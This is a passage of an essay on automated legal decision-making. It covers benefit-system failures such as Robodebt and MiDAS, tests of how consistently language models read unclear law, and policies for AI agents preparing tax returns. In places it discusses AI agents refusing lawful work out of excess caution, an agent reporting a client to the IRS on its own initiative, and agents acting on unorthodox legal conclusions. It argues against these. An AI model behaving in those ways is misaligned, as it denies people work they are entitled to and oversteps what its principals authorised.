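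The argument that BOSCO was only a tool was weak, because a household that receives a refusal can't tell from its own case that the program is refusing every household like it. The security argument was better, since the program handles records about disability and domestic violence. At the hearing, Civio offered to accept only the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare the conditions in that code with those in the law. Agencies could build their systems this way from the start, with the eligibility rules in a separate file with no passwords or database connections. A 2026 Colorado law goes some way towards this by requiring the state to replace its benefits technology with modular systems "built on published, open standards" (Colorado General Assembly).

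### When appeals fix one case at a time

An appeal lets a person explain facts that the program did not consider, but whoever hears it needs the power to change the result. Citron warns that hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Kohl notes that since 2023, federal guidance has prevented US states from using automated systems to decide unemployment claims without human review. Review alone would not have solved Michigan's problem. Its 60,000 findings over 22 months averaged about 130 every working day, and the agency had laid off many of its staff. A few reviewers with that workload could have done little more than approve the program's findings.

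US courts decide how much procedure a person is owed under a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of an extra safeguard against what the safeguard would cost the government. Citron points out that the test works badly when one fault affects many people. Suppose an expert would charge $200,000 to work out how a program reached its result, and the claimant stands to lose $500. A judge who looks only at that claimant will think the expert far too expensive. But if the same fault costs 10,000 people $500 each, their losses total $5 million.

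A class action lets a court consider the $5 million. In Colorado, a class action produced an order within months of the system's launch because the plaintiffs asked for changes to the system, not just money. Claims for compensation took far longer in Michigan, where the state contested them until its Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that people could sue it for damages for denying them due process. Private companies can often avoid class actions by having customers agree to individual arbitration.

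An independent auditor doesn't have to wait for a complaint, so an audit can find errors in people's favour, such as the roughly $90 million that Colorado had overpaid by 2006, and errors that affect people who never appeal. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that courts can't protect people in mass benefit systems through a few individual plaintiffs, and that an agency probably violates due process if it adopts AI without evaluating it. They want agencies to measure whether people or automated systems make more wrongful refusals. An audit also needs to come with a duty to act on its findings, because an auditor can report that 90% of letters contain an error without having any power to stop the next batch.

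### The official, the contractor and the programmer

After a system fails, officials may blame the software, the contractor may point to the officials' instructions, and the programmers may point to the specification. Michigan's contractor maintained MiDAS worked as the state intended. Kohl quotes the company as saying that only bad press led people to suggest that "maybe you should turn it off now". In Colorado, the contractor underestimated the work, the state changed the design partway through, and some counties took no part in developing the system. Elisabeth Arenales, who worked on the lawsuit, said such a project needs "an absolute decision-maker" and this one had none.

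The claimant should not have to work out whether the agency or its contractor was at fault. The agency holds the legal power to grant or refuse the benefit, so it should answer to the claimant in every case and recover the cost from the contractor where the contractor caused the error. Who should ultimately bear the cost depends on how the wrong reading got into the program. In Australia, officials chose averaging, so they are to blame for it. A contractor that mishandles cerebral palsy despite clear instructions should pay for the mistake. If the instructions did not cover the point and the programmer guessed, the agency is at fault for accepting the code without asking what choices it contained, and the contractor is at fault for not disclosing them.

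A contractual duty to refer unclear provisions to the agency would help prevent that last case. Individual programmers can rarely refuse an instruction, and making them personally liable would mostly encourage them to stay quiet. But they need a way to tell someone outside the project that a rule looks unlawful. Australian officials raised doubts within the government about Robodebt's legality, and their superiors ignored them.

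### Are errors in software easier to fix?

Defenders of automation reply that people also misapply the law, and that human mistakes are harder to trace. The record of ordinary benefit offices supports them. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023, nearly half of US refusals of food assistance were improper or came without adequate notice. That figure includes correct refusals with inadequate notice, so some of those applicants may not have qualified, but it is still very high.

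Suppose 100 clerks each handle 1,000 benefit files, and one wrongly averages people's incomes. The mistake puts 1,000 people at risk, a manager may never notice it, and finding the people affected would mean reopening files by hand. A program that makes the same mistake puts all 100,000 at risk. Once someone finds the fault, though, a developer can correct it everywhere with one change, and the agency can search its records for everyone affected. Australia was able to refund hundreds of thousands of people partly because it had recorded how it calculated their debts.

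The defenders are therefore right that software is easier to repair, as long as the agency keeps its records, but they are less convincing on how soon the repair happens. County staff warned Colorado before the launch, tribunal members rejected averaging while Robodebt was running, and Michigan's claimants were protesting well before the agency changed MiDAS. In each case, the people who found the error could not make the agency stop.

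Legislatures could give those early findings more force. If an agency loses, say, ten appeals over the same rule in its software, it should have to suspend the rule or take the question to a court whose ruling binds it in every case. Under such a law, the Australian government could not have kept cancelling individual debts while sending the same demand to everyone else.

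## Testing how a language model reads unclear law

Robodebt's program averaged everyone's income the same way, so once investigators understood the method, they knew how it had treated every claim. A language model that reads the law afresh in each case is harder to investigate. Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example stops coding the rules for the new parents' grant and gives a model the statute and each late claim. No engineer has written a rule for "good cause", so the model's reading comes from its training data, the office's instructions and the wording of the question. That reading may change when the office asks again or the vendor releases a new version.

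A model's training data can matter a great deal. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) compares three models on the EU's and Saudi Arabia's data protection laws. They scored 89% to 93% on the EU law but only 29% to 46% on the Saudi one. Asking in Arabic instead of English made little difference, so the low scores were probably due to limited knowledge of Saudi law rather than poor Arabic.

### Five models and 56 rules

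*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures how much language models disagree when they read the same rule. The rules come from the principles the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. These principles are at least as vague as most statutes, and one requires that a response "minimize overall threats to humanity".

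They adapted 56 of these principles and drew 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Five openly available models then judged whether the chatbot's replies complied with each rule. The researchers treated the models as a panel of "reasonable interpreters", meaning readers who rely on the text, have some legal or practical support for their method and reason consistently. They measured disagreement by entropy:

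```
H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)
```

Here `p` is the share of the panel that finds the reply compliant. If all five agree, the score is 0. One dissenter raises it to 0.72, and two raise it to 0.97.

The panel first applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of those conversations. That share was above 85% for the two rules with the most dissent, one on equality and one on acting solely for humanity's benefit.

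He and colleagues then took the five most divisive rules, used all 5,000 conversations, and told every model to follow the same method of interpretation, trying 12 methods in turn. Two were general approaches, a narrow reading based on the words and a broad reading based on the purpose. The other ten came from the canons of construction, the rules of thumb that courts use to read statutes. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method to follow. But the models agreed more on a rule against making assumptions about the user under many of the methods, and on the rule about humanity's benefit under only a few. A shared canon can make models agree, but someone still has to choose the canon, and judges also disagree about which one to use.

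### What rewriting the rules achieved

Rewriting the rules worked better. For this test, one model judged each reply 12 times, using a different method of interpretation each time. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected ones that reduced disagreement among the judgments. When "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", average entropy, the measure of disagreement, fell from 0.413 to 0.033. A score of 0.413 is what would result if one of the 12 judgments differed from the rest in every conversation, and 0.033 is what would result if that happened in about one conversation in 12.

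The other four rules improved almost as much. Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions saw no substantial change of meaning, but a lawyer might see one. For example, a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture became a duty not to "promote or condone" it. If a user asks for a cake recipe, a reply that contains only the recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so a literal reader would find that it breaches the original rule but not the new one. Since few people ask a chatbot about torture, much of the improvement may have come from cases like this, where the original wording barely made sense.

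The benefits office can't use this method on its own statute, because only the legislature can change the words. A ministry drafting a regulation could use it to find phrases that the panel's readers interpret differently before the regulation takes effect. The ministry would still have to check that the readers agree on the meaning it intended, because He and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee this.

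### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

Judges have begun to ask language models what words mean. In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under James Snell's insurance policy. According to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, he found the dictionaries unsatisfying and had a clerk ask ChatGPT. He thought its answer was "less nutty than I had feared". In his written opinion, reproduced in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), he proposed only that judges consider whether models might inform their analysis.

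That September, in *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether "physically restrained" covered someone threatened with a gun. This time Newsom asked several models the same question repeatedly to see how the answers varied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024). Both of Newsom's opinions were concurrences, which other judges need not follow.

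Newsom reasoned that because models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads, they can predict how ordinary people use words. Purushothama, Min and colleagues object in *Prompting from the bench* (2025) that a model may instead repeat what people say about words in dictionaries or online discussions, which can differ from how people use those words.

Researchers tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, wording the question about each dispute in nine ways. Some changes were tiny, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". A model gave the same answer to all nine versions in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. That figure overstates the models' inconsistency, because the nine versions included asking whether they "disagree" that someone is "not covered", which confuses people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer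 to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes.

Purushothama and colleagues also compared GPT-4's answers with those of more than 1,300 people. Even with the best wording and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of disputes, while answering "covered" every time would have matched it in 61%. In one dispute, a sculptor whose policy covered a sudden flow of "water" filled a bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", an answer that only 17% of people gave.

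These models are now old, and the researchers deliberately chose mostly ones with little training beyond the initial stage, so the results provide little evidence about current systems. The objection about dictionaries still applies to better models, because a model could give the same answer to every wording and still be repeating dictionary definitions. Finding out whether it is requires comparing its answers with those of ordinary people.

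A lawyer can also try different wordings until a model gives the desired answer. The legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel reply that a model only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, and that lawyers already pick the dictionaries that suit their case. But an opponent can check other dictionaries, while nobody outside the lawyer's office knows how many prompts the lawyer tried.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. But surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Legal Tech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judge's AI Use* (2026) quotes Judge Edith Jones's warning, borrowed from a senator, that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

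### GPT-5 against 61 judges

Models can follow the law more closely than judges do, at least in experiments. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that two other scholars had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A woman was badly hurt in a car accident while her friend was driving, and a court put her pain and suffering at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but only $250,000 under Kansas law as the case papers described it. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

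The experimenters told some that they sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires applying the law of the state where the accident happened. They told others that they sat in South Dakota, where a standard points to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied the location of the accident and which of the two friends seemed more sympathetic.

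GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, whereas the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy for either person had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. But the judges chose Nebraska law, which meant full compensation, in 69% of cases, although it was the expected answer in only 54%. Some judges may have misread the facts, and others may have thought it unjust to cap the damages of a seriously injured woman.

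GPT-5's perfect score is more impressive for Wyoming than for South Dakota. Under the South Dakota materials, the shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there, and Posner and Saran doubt that this was an error. If they are right, GPT-5 treated a standard as a rule in all 100 South Dakota runs, much as a programmer does when assigning a number to "reasonable".

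Most of the other models also followed the expected law more often than the judges did. Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 90%, but GPT-4.1, a later release than GPT-4o, scored only 50%. It did not apply the Wyoming rule and always chose the law of the shared home state, which was right every time for South Dakota and wrong every time for Wyoming.

In an earlier study, *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. GPT-4o followed precedent, and sympathy for the defendant had little effect on its decisions. The judges gave precedent less weight and were more lenient to a sympathetic defendant. Law students given the same case behaved more like GPT-4o. Whether GPT-4o's closer adherence to precedent is a strength depends on how far one thinks judges should depart from formal law to avoid an injustice.

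### Tax questions that have an answer key

Tax returns make a cleaner test because accountants can prepare the correct answers in advance. When *TaxCalcBench* appeared in 2025, the best models completed fewer than a third of its returns correctly. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on returns for the 2025 tax year. GPT-6 got 38% of them completely right on its own and 66% with web search. It got all of them right after turning the tax forms into a program and correcting the program against sample returns. The unaided score is low partly because a return had to be completely right to count. GPT-6 had 83% of the individual entries right.

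Preparing a tax return also involves asking for missing facts. In *TaxLab*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab, models had to question a simulated taxpayer. Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most returns with every key field right (64.0%), and Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome most often (81.8%).

Models are worse at deciding which authority governs a question than at doing calculations. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, asks research questions mostly about US corporate tax. The best score was 88% on calculations but 71% on disputes and precedents. No model gave a fully correct answer to even half the questions.

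One of the benchmark's public questions concerns tax credits in New York and California. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and 11 of those missed the same required point about New York, so asking a second model might not have exposed the omission.

All these benchmarks depend on an answer key that experts accept. A key for the electrician's return would contain the IRS's reading of "required" overtime, so a model that deducted $10,000 would be marked wrong even though a court might allow the deduction. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a legal question as hard if competent experts are likely to disagree about it, and identifies such questions by looking for appeals with a dissenting judge. These questions have no uncontroversial answer to put in a key.

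### Asking the same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the cases. They then asked three models 20 times who should win each case, with the settings as close to deterministic as possible.

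Over repeated runs of the same questions, Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of them, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in how much weight each argument received. Someone who saw only one answer would have read a competent opinion, with no sign that another run might reach the opposite conclusion.

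The models' answers matched the court's majority between 46% and 54% of the time. These are 2024 models, but a newer one that scored 90% would not necessarily be better at law. The cases might have been in its training data, or it might be good at predicting how judges vote. On a three-judge panel, one changed vote would have reversed the "correct" answer.

### A test procedure

These studies suggest a test that a benefits office, a software company or a claimants' charity could run on its own questions.

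1. Choose the questions. Include some with settled answers as controls and some on which courts or tribunals have split. Change the names and incidental details, and have a lawyer check that the changes don't affect the law.
2. Repeat the exact question at least 20 times. Rivet, which tests models on tax work, counts how often a model is right five times in a row. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right each time would manage that only 33% of the time.
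3. Paraphrase it. Write about ten versions that a lawyer agrees mean the same thing, and leave out double negatives.
4. Swap the parties. Put the office's argument first, then the parent's. Ask once as the office's adviser and once as the parent's. The facts are the same, so the legal answer should be too.
5. Vary the model. Use models from different companies, and repeat the whole test before adopting a new version.
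6. Let the model answer that the law is unsettled, and remove the governing authority from a few questions to see whether it notices. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar test, because a model that must always choose may cite the wrong ruling with confidence.
7. Compare the answers with the split rulings. See which side the model takes and whether it identifies the point on which the judges disagreed.
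8. Record the spread from the lowest result to the highest, along with every prompt, answer, date and model version. An average would hide the differences.

The table shows invented results, for illustration, on whether a parent had good cause for a late claim. Each number is how many of 100 answers were "yes".

| Reason for the late claim | Same wording | Reworded | Parties swapped | Second model | Tribunal rulings (invented) |
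|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All against the parent |
| Parent was in intensive care | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 | All for the parent |
| Parent misread the leaflet | 96 | 58 | 31 | 12 | 5 for, 4 against |
| Hospital gave the wrong deadline | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 6 for, 5 against |

The first two rows are the controls, and both models pass them. In the third row, the first model looks almost certain until the tester changes the wording. Across the four wordings, its results range from 12 to 96. They average 49, which is close to the tribunals' near-even split only by coincidence. The tribunals disagreed about what the statute required, whereas the first model's answer depended partly on whose argument came first.

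The last row is easier to misread because the results differ by only three points, so a tester who checked only stability would pass the model. But the tribunals are almost evenly divided, and both models in effect apply one side's reading. The office would pay every parent whose hospital gave the wrong deadline, under a reading that no official chose and no court has confirmed. If the results had been close to zero, the office would have refused all of these parents just as consistently.

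Testing a short question this way costs little, but research questions cost more. Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $13 per question on Vals AI's benchmark. At that price, the 400 answers in one row would cost around $5,300. An office could start with fewer runs and add more where the answers begin to differ.

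## Setting what an AI agent may do when the law is unclear

Testing can reveal that a model favours one side of an open legal question, but somebody still has to decide what the model should do. This decision matters more when the model works as an agent, because it then files the tax return, agrees the contract, removes the post or refuses the loan itself. It may have acted thousands of times before anyone asks which reading of the law it followed.

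Suppose an AI agent had prepared the 2025 return for the electrician with double-time pay. The IRS's narrow reading of the statute allows a deduction of $5,000, which saves $1,100 in tax, and the broader reading allows $10,000. Suppose too that no court has ruled on the point and a good tax lawyer would give the narrow reading a 60% chance of winning, but the agent still has to enter a number on the form.

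### Whose reading?

The company that develops the model has the widest reach. It can train the model to follow official guidance or refuse certain requests, and every business that builds on the model inherits that training. The business that deploys the agent, here a tax-software company, writes the agent's standing instructions, picks the legal sources it can search and decides which questions go to staff. The electrician supplies the facts and can approve or reject the return. The IRS can influence the agent only indirectly, by publishing guidance for it to find and by penalising taxpayers whose positions the IRS successfully challenges.

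If no one chooses a reading, it will come from the model's training. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* found that models generally default to broad interpretations of rules. That default is not neutral, because reading a tax deduction broadly helps the taxpayer, while reading a ban on certain posts broadly means more posts are removed.

Unless Congress has delegated the question to the IRS, these parties can decide only what the agent does until a court rules on what the statute means. The electrician has a good claim to make that decision because the electrician pays if it goes wrong. A lender has a much weaker claim to decide how its agent applies fair-lending law, because the rejected applicant bears the loss.

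### Published rules for models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions at five levels (root, system, developer, user and guideline). The rule "Comply with applicable laws" is at the system level, so OpenAI can vary it but neither the tax company nor the electrician can switch it off. If the electrician told the agent to invent overtime, it should refuse. But the rule includes no method for choosing between two readings of the same law, so it doesn't determine which deduction to enter.

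OpenAI's rules on unclear instructions are more useful here. An agent that is unsure what the user wants should be cautious, avoid irreversible harm and ask questions where appropriate. These rules concern the user's wishes, but they also apply fairly well to doubts about the law. An agent that applied them to the electrician's return would probably show both figures before filing.

OpenAI also requires a "scope of autonomy", an agreed limit on what an agent may do and when it must stop for approval. It suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check. A tax company could put its policy on unclear law in that record. The field names below are OpenAI's and the values are invented:

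```
allowed_tools:       tax_forms, irs_guidance
max_cost:            $50
latest_time:         15 April, 18:00
additional_details:  if two readings of the law change the tax by
                     more than $100, show the client both results
                     and wait for an answer before filing
```

The $100 threshold is meant to prevent constant questions. OpenAI warns that people who must confirm every trivial step get into the habit of approving everything.

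Obeying the law is also separate from enforcing it. OpenAI's models must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", so an agent that notices an excessive claim in last year's return may tell the electrician but shouldn't report it to the IRS on its own initiative. OpenAI has since revised the document, for instance to add principles for teenage users (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

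Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original 2023 version borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its values could conflict, and it gave limited guidance on which should prevail. The 2026 revision drops the borrowed legal texts and tries to deal with such conflicts. This helps only indirectly with the electrician's return, where the doubt is about what one statute means.

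### One return under five policies

| Policy | Deduction entered | If the narrow reading is right | If the broad reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the strictest reading | $5,000 | Correct | Electrician overpays $1,100 |
| Predict the court | $5,000 | Correct | Electrician overpays $1,100 |
| Follow the client's defensible reading | $10,000 | Electrician owes $1,100 plus interest | Correct |
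| Ask a person | Whatever the person chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Decline to fill in the line | None | Electrician overpays $1,100 | Electrician overpays $2,200 |

An agent that takes the strictest reading doesn't have to estimate what a court would do, and it keeps the electrician clear of penalties. But this protects the tax company from complaints at the electrician's expense, because customers complain about a penalty but seldom about a deduction they never knew they could claim. It is also not always obvious which reading is strictest, since a payroll agent that reads an overtime exemption narrowly is strict with the employer but generous to the worker.

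An agent that predicts the court's ruling reaches the same figure here, but only while the narrow reading is more likely to win. If a new judgment cut that reading's chances from 60% to 45%, the predicting agent would switch to $10,000 and a strict one would not. Two models that put the chances at 51% and 49% would claim different amounts. The prediction also has to ignore the chance that the return won't be audited, because an agent that counted it might claim the larger amount every time. US rules already forbid tax advisers to count on a return escaping audit.

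Accountants often follow a client's defensible reading of the law. Under US tax law, a taxpayer who has a reasonable basis for a position and discloses it on the return can generally avoid a penalty. With a 40% chance of gaining $1,100, the broad reading is worth about $440 to the electrician before interest and the cost of a dispute. The IRS also learns from the disclosure that somebody disagrees with it. But a fluent model can find an argument for almost anything, so the company needs to set a minimum chance of winning in court, such as one in three, for any position the agent takes.

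Asking a person works only if that person can answer the question. The electrician can say whether $1,100 is worth the risk but probably can't say what "required" means in the statute. A tax lawyer can, but might charge $400 to advise on a claim worth $440. If the company asks the lawyer once on behalf of 20,000 customers, the advice costs two cents per customer. One lawyer's opinion then decides 20,000 returns, so the company should at least tell its customers that the answer is an opinion.

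Leaving the line blank is wrong under either reading, because both allow at least $5,000. Declining makes more sense for acts that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or cutting off someone's benefits, but only if the agent declines early enough for a person to take over.

For this return, the agent should explain the two figures, let the electrician choose, and enter $5,000 if the electrician doesn't answer before the deadline. The client's preference should count for much less when someone else bears the loss. For example, a home-care business's payroll agent should send a doubtful case to the Labor Department or a lawyer and pay the overtime in the meantime.

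### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should refuse both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. Earlier schemes for law-abiding machines mostly involved translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that models can now read statutes and judgments, so an agent could follow a broad body of law without anyone first translating it into code.

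They also propose that the law impose duties on the agent itself, as it does on human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which analyses the proposal, traces this idea to agency law. An assumption in agency law is that employees must obey the law regardless of their employer's orders.

O'Keefe and colleagues treat how an AI agent should handle unclear law as an open research question. An agent could rely on its own legal judgement, but it might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, because this ties the agent to a human source of authority. US federal judges do something similar when they must apply state law on a point the state's courts haven't settled. They make an "*Erie* guess" about how the state's highest court would decide.

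A federal judge making such a guess has to ignore some true facts, such as the fact that a state judge takes bribes. Likewise, an agent must not predict that it would win because it could hide evidence, intimidate a juror or persuade the president to grant a pardon. These acts could change the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal.

Predicting how a court would rule helps little where no court is likely to hear the question, as with many rules that bind the US executive branch. It also doesn't distinguish a good-faith interpretation from a rationalisation. The party-swapping test described earlier would help with that. If an agent finds the broad reading correct when it works for taxpayers and wrong when it works for the IRS, it is arguing for its client rather than interpreting the statute.

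O'Keefe and colleagues suggest enforcing the duty by letting people cancel disadvantageous contracts that a lawless agent induced them to sign, and by having courts set aside official directives that such an agent issued. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks an ID showing it had passed tests of law-following, and computer chips could block uncertified agents. These measures suit clear violations better than doubtful ones. For example, a certificate can confirm that an agent refuses to commit fraud, but not that $5,000 is the right deduction.

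More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), some objected that treating agents as having legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Others thought duties without rights would be unworkable, because a fair ruling that an agent broke the law might require giving it a lawyer and an appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the first objection by proposing that developers and users should themselves have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. This answer is convincing only if a court can enforce that duty against developers and users.

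### Legal alignment and a register of agents

Research on legal alignment covers more than refusing illegal acts. Kolt and colleagues divide it into work on the content of law, its methods of interpretation and its institutions. In the case of the electrician's return, the content of tax law rules out invented overtime. The methods of interpretation include a presumption that every word in a statute has some effect, which supports the narrow reading of "required". The institutions include agency law, under which a human agent must sometimes ask the client for clarification.

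The methods can also produce different answers. A textualist agent, which follows the words of the law, would probably deduct $5,000. A purposivist agent, which looks to the law's aim, might deduct $10,000 because the official form calls the deduction "No Tax on Overtime". Kolt and colleagues list the interpretive method among the choices required to design such an agent, along with the jurisdiction, the bodies of law it must follow, the level of assurance and the means of enforcement. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose the jurisdiction.

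*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) addresses what it calls the "legal attribution gap": technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority to act. The paper's proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each agent and link it to at least one identified person or company. A machine-readable legal instrument would set the limits of the agent's authority, and software would check the agent's acts against it as they happened. The instrument could include the statutes and judgments in force at that moment, and the design includes a way to revoke the agent's authority.

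In the tax example, the register would identify the company behind the agent, which helps more with deciding whom to sue than with deciding what the law means. The instrument might forbid any deduction that goes beyond IRS guidance, and the check would then block the $10,000 deduction. But whoever wrote that clause would have chosen the narrow reading, much as a programmer does, and Blycha and colleagues include drafting among the limits of their design. A clause that only required the agent to comply with tax law would leave the software with the same two readings.

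### Too much law, bad law and several laws

Legislators write many rules without expecting anyone to enforce them in full. If agents obeyed every rule to the letter, those rules would have effects that nobody intended. Participants in the Cambridge workshop compared this to traffic cameras, which annoy even people who support the speed limit. Excessive caution can also be dangerous. In one Lawfare example, an autonomous weapon wrongly refuses to fire on a lawful target, endangering the soldiers relying on it. Agents may also refuse some groups more often than others. A model that has learned that men commit more violent crime might refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman, which could itself break discrimination law.

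O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an agent need not follow every law with equal rigour, since refraining from murder and respecting the constitution matter far more than never jaywalking. They also accept that an agent should probably be able to take some actions that may turn out to be unlawful, partly because it is hard to predict how a law will apply. This deals with trivial rules, but somebody must decide which laws an agent may treat as trivial. A legislature should make that decision, because a company would be tempted to include the laws that cost it money.

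Unjust laws are a harder problem because a perfectly obedient agent would carry out a cruel order that human officials might refuse or slow down. An agent can refuse illegal acts without having to perform every legal one, which partly addresses this. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound, to which developers can add ethical limits. The difficulty remains when a law commands something wrong. OpenAI makes its rule on following local law subject to principles that forbid, among other things, using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. Most people would welcome that limit, but it means a private company decides which statutes its models won't help carry out. This is acceptable because the listed abuses are extreme. That reason would not justify a company using the same power over tax or employment law.

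Agents also work across borders. Suppose a shop in Ohio uses an agent to sell shoes to a customer in Germany, who changes her mind after ten days. The shop's terms forbid returns, but EU law generally gives online shoppers 14 days to withdraw. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the servers, the developer, the deploying business, the user and the people affected as possible grounds for choosing which law applies. OpenAI mentions the locations of the developer and the user as examples. If the user is the shop, both could be in the United States, which would leave out the customer's location.

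Courts already have rules for such conflicts. European courts, for example, would normally protect a German consumer whom the shop had targeted, and an agent can look that up. An agent could also follow the strictest law everywhere, which works for the shoe sale but fails when one law requires what another forbids. The mortgage industry alleges that New Jersey's disparate-impact rule and federal law conflict in this way. A person should decide such cases, because the agent cannot comply with both laws.

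### Twenty thousand returns

A wrong reading of one return costs $1,100. Suppose the tax company has 20,000 customers in the electrician's position. An agent that always uses the narrow reading would get none of their returns wrong if that reading is upheld, and all 20,000 wrong if it is rejected. Human preparers would disagree about which reading to use. The table shows how many returns would be wrong if 60% of preparers used the narrow reading, and if they split evenly.

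| Who prepares the returns | Narrow reading wins (60% chance) | Broad reading wins (40% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, always narrow | 0 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| People, 60% narrow and 40% broad | 8,000 | 12,000 | 9,600 |
| People, evenly split | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The average weights each result by its chance. For the 60/40 split it is 60% of 8,000 plus 40% of 12,000, or 9,600. More generally, if a share `s` of the returns uses the narrow reading and that reading has a chance `p` of winning:

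```
average errors = 20,000 × [ p·(1 − s) + (1 − p)·s ]
```

With `p` at 0.6, the average number of errors falls steadily as `s` rises, so it is lowest when every return uses the narrow reading. But the worst case gets worse once more than half the returns use that reading. The single agent could make 20,000 errors, costing its customers $22 million, while the 60/40 split could make at most 12,000, costing $13.2 million.

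The result is all-or-nothing only because the agent applies the same reading to every case and one ruling decides them all. If the agent instead faced 20,000 unrelated questions, and for each chose a reading with a 60% chance of being correct, it would still make about 8,000 errors on average, but the total would nearly always fall between 7,800 and 8,200.

Uniformity may also keep the question out of court. With the 60/40 split, 8,000 people claim the larger deduction. If the IRS refused them all and one in 1,000 sued, judges would hear eight cases. If the agent files 20,000 narrow returns, the IRS has nothing to refuse, and the narrow reading stands because nobody has challenged it. If the agent always used the broad reading instead, 20,000 claims for the larger deduction would soon attract the agency's attention. The risk is therefore greatest when agents use the reading preferred by the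 authority that would otherwise bring the dispute.

Delay makes the errors permanent because US taxpayers generally have three years from filing to claim a refund. If a court adopted the broad reading within two years, the company could help all 20,000 customers recover their money, but if the ruling came after five years, most could no longer claim their 2025 refunds.

Randomising the readings would preserve the disagreement, but it would treat identical customers differently for no reason they would accept. The company could instead publish the open legal questions on which its agent uses a single reading. It could also invite a few willing customers to claim the larger deduction with full disclosure, since one well-prepared test case would help the other customers more than 8,000 accidental ones.

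Courts would acquire a similar power over agents. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change how every law-following agent behaves. This would magnify the judge's mistakes and attract pressure on the judiciary. They suggest that a panel of randomly chosen district judges should hear such disputes first. A simpler precaution is for agents to apply a ruling only in the territory where it applies to everyone else.

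### Who is liable for the agent's reading

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't owe tax or pay damages. If its reading of the law is rejected, the electrician owes the tax and interest, just as with ordinary tax software. Whether the company must compensate the electrician is less clear.

The nearest precedent that Blycha and colleagues cite is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's written policy did not allow it. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the customer compensation. The rule was the airline's own, however, so nobody doubted the right answer. A company whose agent follows a reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute has a better defence, because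 a company that was careful is not negligent even if its reading turns out to be wrong.

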